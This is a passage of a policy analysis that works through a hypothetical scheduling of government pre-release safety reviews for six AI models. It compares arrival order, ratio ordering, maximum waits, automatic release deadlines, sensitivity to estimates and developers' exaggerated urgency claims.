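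Nearly all of the saving comes from moving two applications, the defence model and the fix, which could both meet a strict test of urgency. If officials expedited only these two and kept the other four in arrival order, the total would be 229, which is 2 units more than if they also ordered those four by ratio.

That result is partly luck, because the flagship arrived first. Across all possible arrival orders of the four ordinary applications, the average total is 259 and the worst is 291. Even the worst is far below 437.5, so an agency that trusts its judgement about emergencies but not its other estimates can still get most of the benefit.

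### A maximum wait for the small firm

In the best order, the small firm's review finishes in week 24, which is 11 weeks later than in arrival order. If a maximum wait meant it had to finish by week 16, the best order would be defence, fix, small firm, flagship, update, open-weight. The total would then be 254, which is 27 units more than without the limit, mostly because the flagship would finish four weeks later.

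If the limit were week 17 instead of week 16, the small firm's review could follow those of the defence model, the fix and the flagship, which take 13 weeks together. The total would be 230, so protecting the small firm would worsen it by 3 units instead of 27. The week-16 limit would also worsen the total by only 3 if the flagship's review took seven weeks instead of eight. No agency can predict the length of a review that precisely, so officials shouldn't assume they know how much a limit this tight will worsen the total.

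The method suggested earlier sets the maximum wait at the wait in arrival order plus the length of two average reviews. In arrival order, the small firm would have waited nine weeks, and the average review here takes four, so the firm's review would have to start by week 17 and finish by week 21. Expediting the two urgent applications and keeping the rest in arrival order meets this limit, at a cost of 2 units.

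Officials also have to plan for a limit before an application reaches it. The small firm's review must start by week 12 to finish by week 16, but in the best order the team is reviewing the flagship from week 5 to week 13. If officials waited until the application was overdue, they would have to interrupt the flagship's review or miss the limit.

### If unreviewed models can be released in week 12

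Now suppose that a developer can release its model as soon as its review is finished, or at the end of week 12 even if it isn't. The team can no longer review everything in time. Reviewing the flagship, the defence model and the update prevents the most harm, 66.5 units, but takes all 12 weeks, so the open-weight model is released without a review.

Extending the limit by two weeks would give the team time to review both the flagship and the open-weight model, which would prevent 100 units of harm. But the defence model and the fix would wait until week 14 and come out unreviewed. The extension would prevent another 33.5 units of harm from flaws and add 92 units of delay.

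The table adds the cost of delay to the harm that reviews could have prevented but didn't.

| Rule | Reviewed, in order | Delay cost | Harm not prevented | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No release without a review | Defence, fix, flagship, update, open-weight, small firm | 227 | 0 | 227 |
| Automatic release in week 12, preventing the most harm | Defence, flagship, update | 217 | 43 | 260 |
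| Automatic release in week 12, lowest total | Defence, fix, update, open-weight | 187 | 62 | 249 |
| Automatic release in week 14, preventing the most harm | Flagship, open-weight | 309 | 9.5 | 318.5 |
| Flagship and open-weight model must wait, others released in week 12 | Defence, fix, flagship, open-weight | 212 | 2.5 | 214.5 |

The best of these rules holds back only the flagship and the open-weight model, whose flaws could do the most harm. The team still reviews the defence model and the fix first. The flagship comes out in week 13, a week after the general limit, and the open-weight model in week 19. The update and the small firm's model come out unreviewed in week 12, which adds 2.5 units of harm but reduces the losses from delay by more than that. Officials could use a short preliminary test to decide which models to hold.

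Automatic release does worst when the limit is short compared with the time reviews take. Twelve weeks is close to the 90 days in an earlier draft of the American executive order. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the administration pulled that draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried about competition from China. Within the signed order's 30 days, the team could review neither the flagship nor the open-weight model, and could prevent at most 6.5 of the 109.5 units of harm. Real reviews might go faster because assessments under the order can build on evaluations that the testing centre has already done, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out.

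### Doubling and halving the estimates

Officials would be guessing most of the delay costs. The next table assumes that no model can be released without a review, and shows how the best order changes if one cost is actually twice or half the estimate.

| Application | Delay cost doubled | Delay cost halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-defence model | No change | Fix goes first |
| Safety fix | Fix goes first | No change |
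| Flagship | No change | Ties with the update |
| Minor update | Ties with the flagship | Goes behind the open-weight model |
| Open-weight model | Goes ahead of the update | Goes last |
| Small firm's model | Goes ahead of the open-weight model | No change |

The defence model and the fix take the first two places in every case, and the flagship comes third or ties for third. The order of the remaining three depends on guesses, but getting it wrong makes little difference. If officials kept to the original plan, they would lose 12 units from the worst of these errors, compared with the 210.5 they save by abandoning arrival order. The same is true if they misjudge the length of one review by a factor of two. The fix would stay ahead of the flagship unless the fix's review took more than five weeks.

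Two errors together can have a larger effect than one. If the flagship's delay cost is double the estimate and the fix's is half, the flagship should be reviewed before the fix.

The choice between the flagship and the open-weight model under automatic release is much less certain. If officials count only the harm that reviews prevent, the flagship is the better choice as long as its review prevents more than 41 units, and the estimate is 60. If they also count delay, that threshold rises to 71, so the open-weight model is the better choice at the same estimate. Nobody could estimate the harm from a new model's flaws well enough to settle the choice. Making both models wait for a review avoids it, and also gives the lowest total in the table if all the harm estimates are doubled or halved. Automatic release would do better if the true harm were less than about 40% of the estimates.

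The length of reviews matters more for the default than for the order. If every review took twice as long, the best order would stay the same, but the team couldn't finish reviewing the flagship by week 12 or even week 14. If every review took half as long, the team could finish all six by week 12, and the default wouldn't matter. If only the flagship's review were shortened, from eight weeks to four, the team could review the flagship, the open-weight model and the fix by week 12.

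### An exaggerated claim

Suppose the flagship's developer exaggerates how much the delay harms other people. Doubling the true figure of 8 does not move the flagship up the queue, because its ratio rises only to 2, still below the fix's 2.5. If the developer claims 25, the flagship goes first and finishes five weeks sooner, but the defence model and the fix each finish eight weeks later, and the total rises by 72 units.

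The small firm would have to exaggerate more but would also gain more. If it claims 5 instead of 1, it moves ahead of the flagship and finishes in week 9 instead of week 24, which adds 27 units to the total. Neither claim would work if officials expedited only applications that met the test of urgency and kept the rest in arrival order, because the developers' figures would then not affect the ordinary queue.

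A false claim of emergency is harder to guard against. If the defence model's true delay cost is 1 instead of 9, reviewing it first adds 29.5 units to the total delay cost compared with the best order. If the emergency is real but officials treat the delay cost as 1, the model finishes review in week 14 instead of week 3, which adds 58.5 units. Wrongly refusing the claim is therefore about twice as harmful as wrongly accepting it. In the earlier queueing example it was about twenty times as harmful, so officials shouldn't rely on a particular ratio.

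### An urgent application in week 4

A seventh application arrives in week 4. It needs two weeks of review, and each week of delay costs 12 units. The team has finished the defence model and is halfway through the fix. If it finishes the fix and then reviews the new application, the new review ends in week 7. The four ordinary applications each wait two weeks longer, which costs 23 units. Putting the new application at the end of the queue would have cost 228 more units for that application's delay alone.

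Interrupting the fix would save only 2 units, and one day of lost work would cancel that out. If the same application arrived in week 6 instead, the team would be a week into the flagship's long review. Interrupting it would save 68 units, or 56.5 if the team lost all the work it had done on the flagship. An agency should therefore compare the time left on the current review with the work it would lose, rather than ban interruptions altogether.

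The arrival in week 4 also means that protecting the small firm with the week-17 limit makes the schedule 27 units worse, up from 3, because the flagship can no longer go ahead of the small firm's model without breaking that limit. The week-21 limit still makes the schedule 2 units worse, and the small firm's review finishes in week 20.
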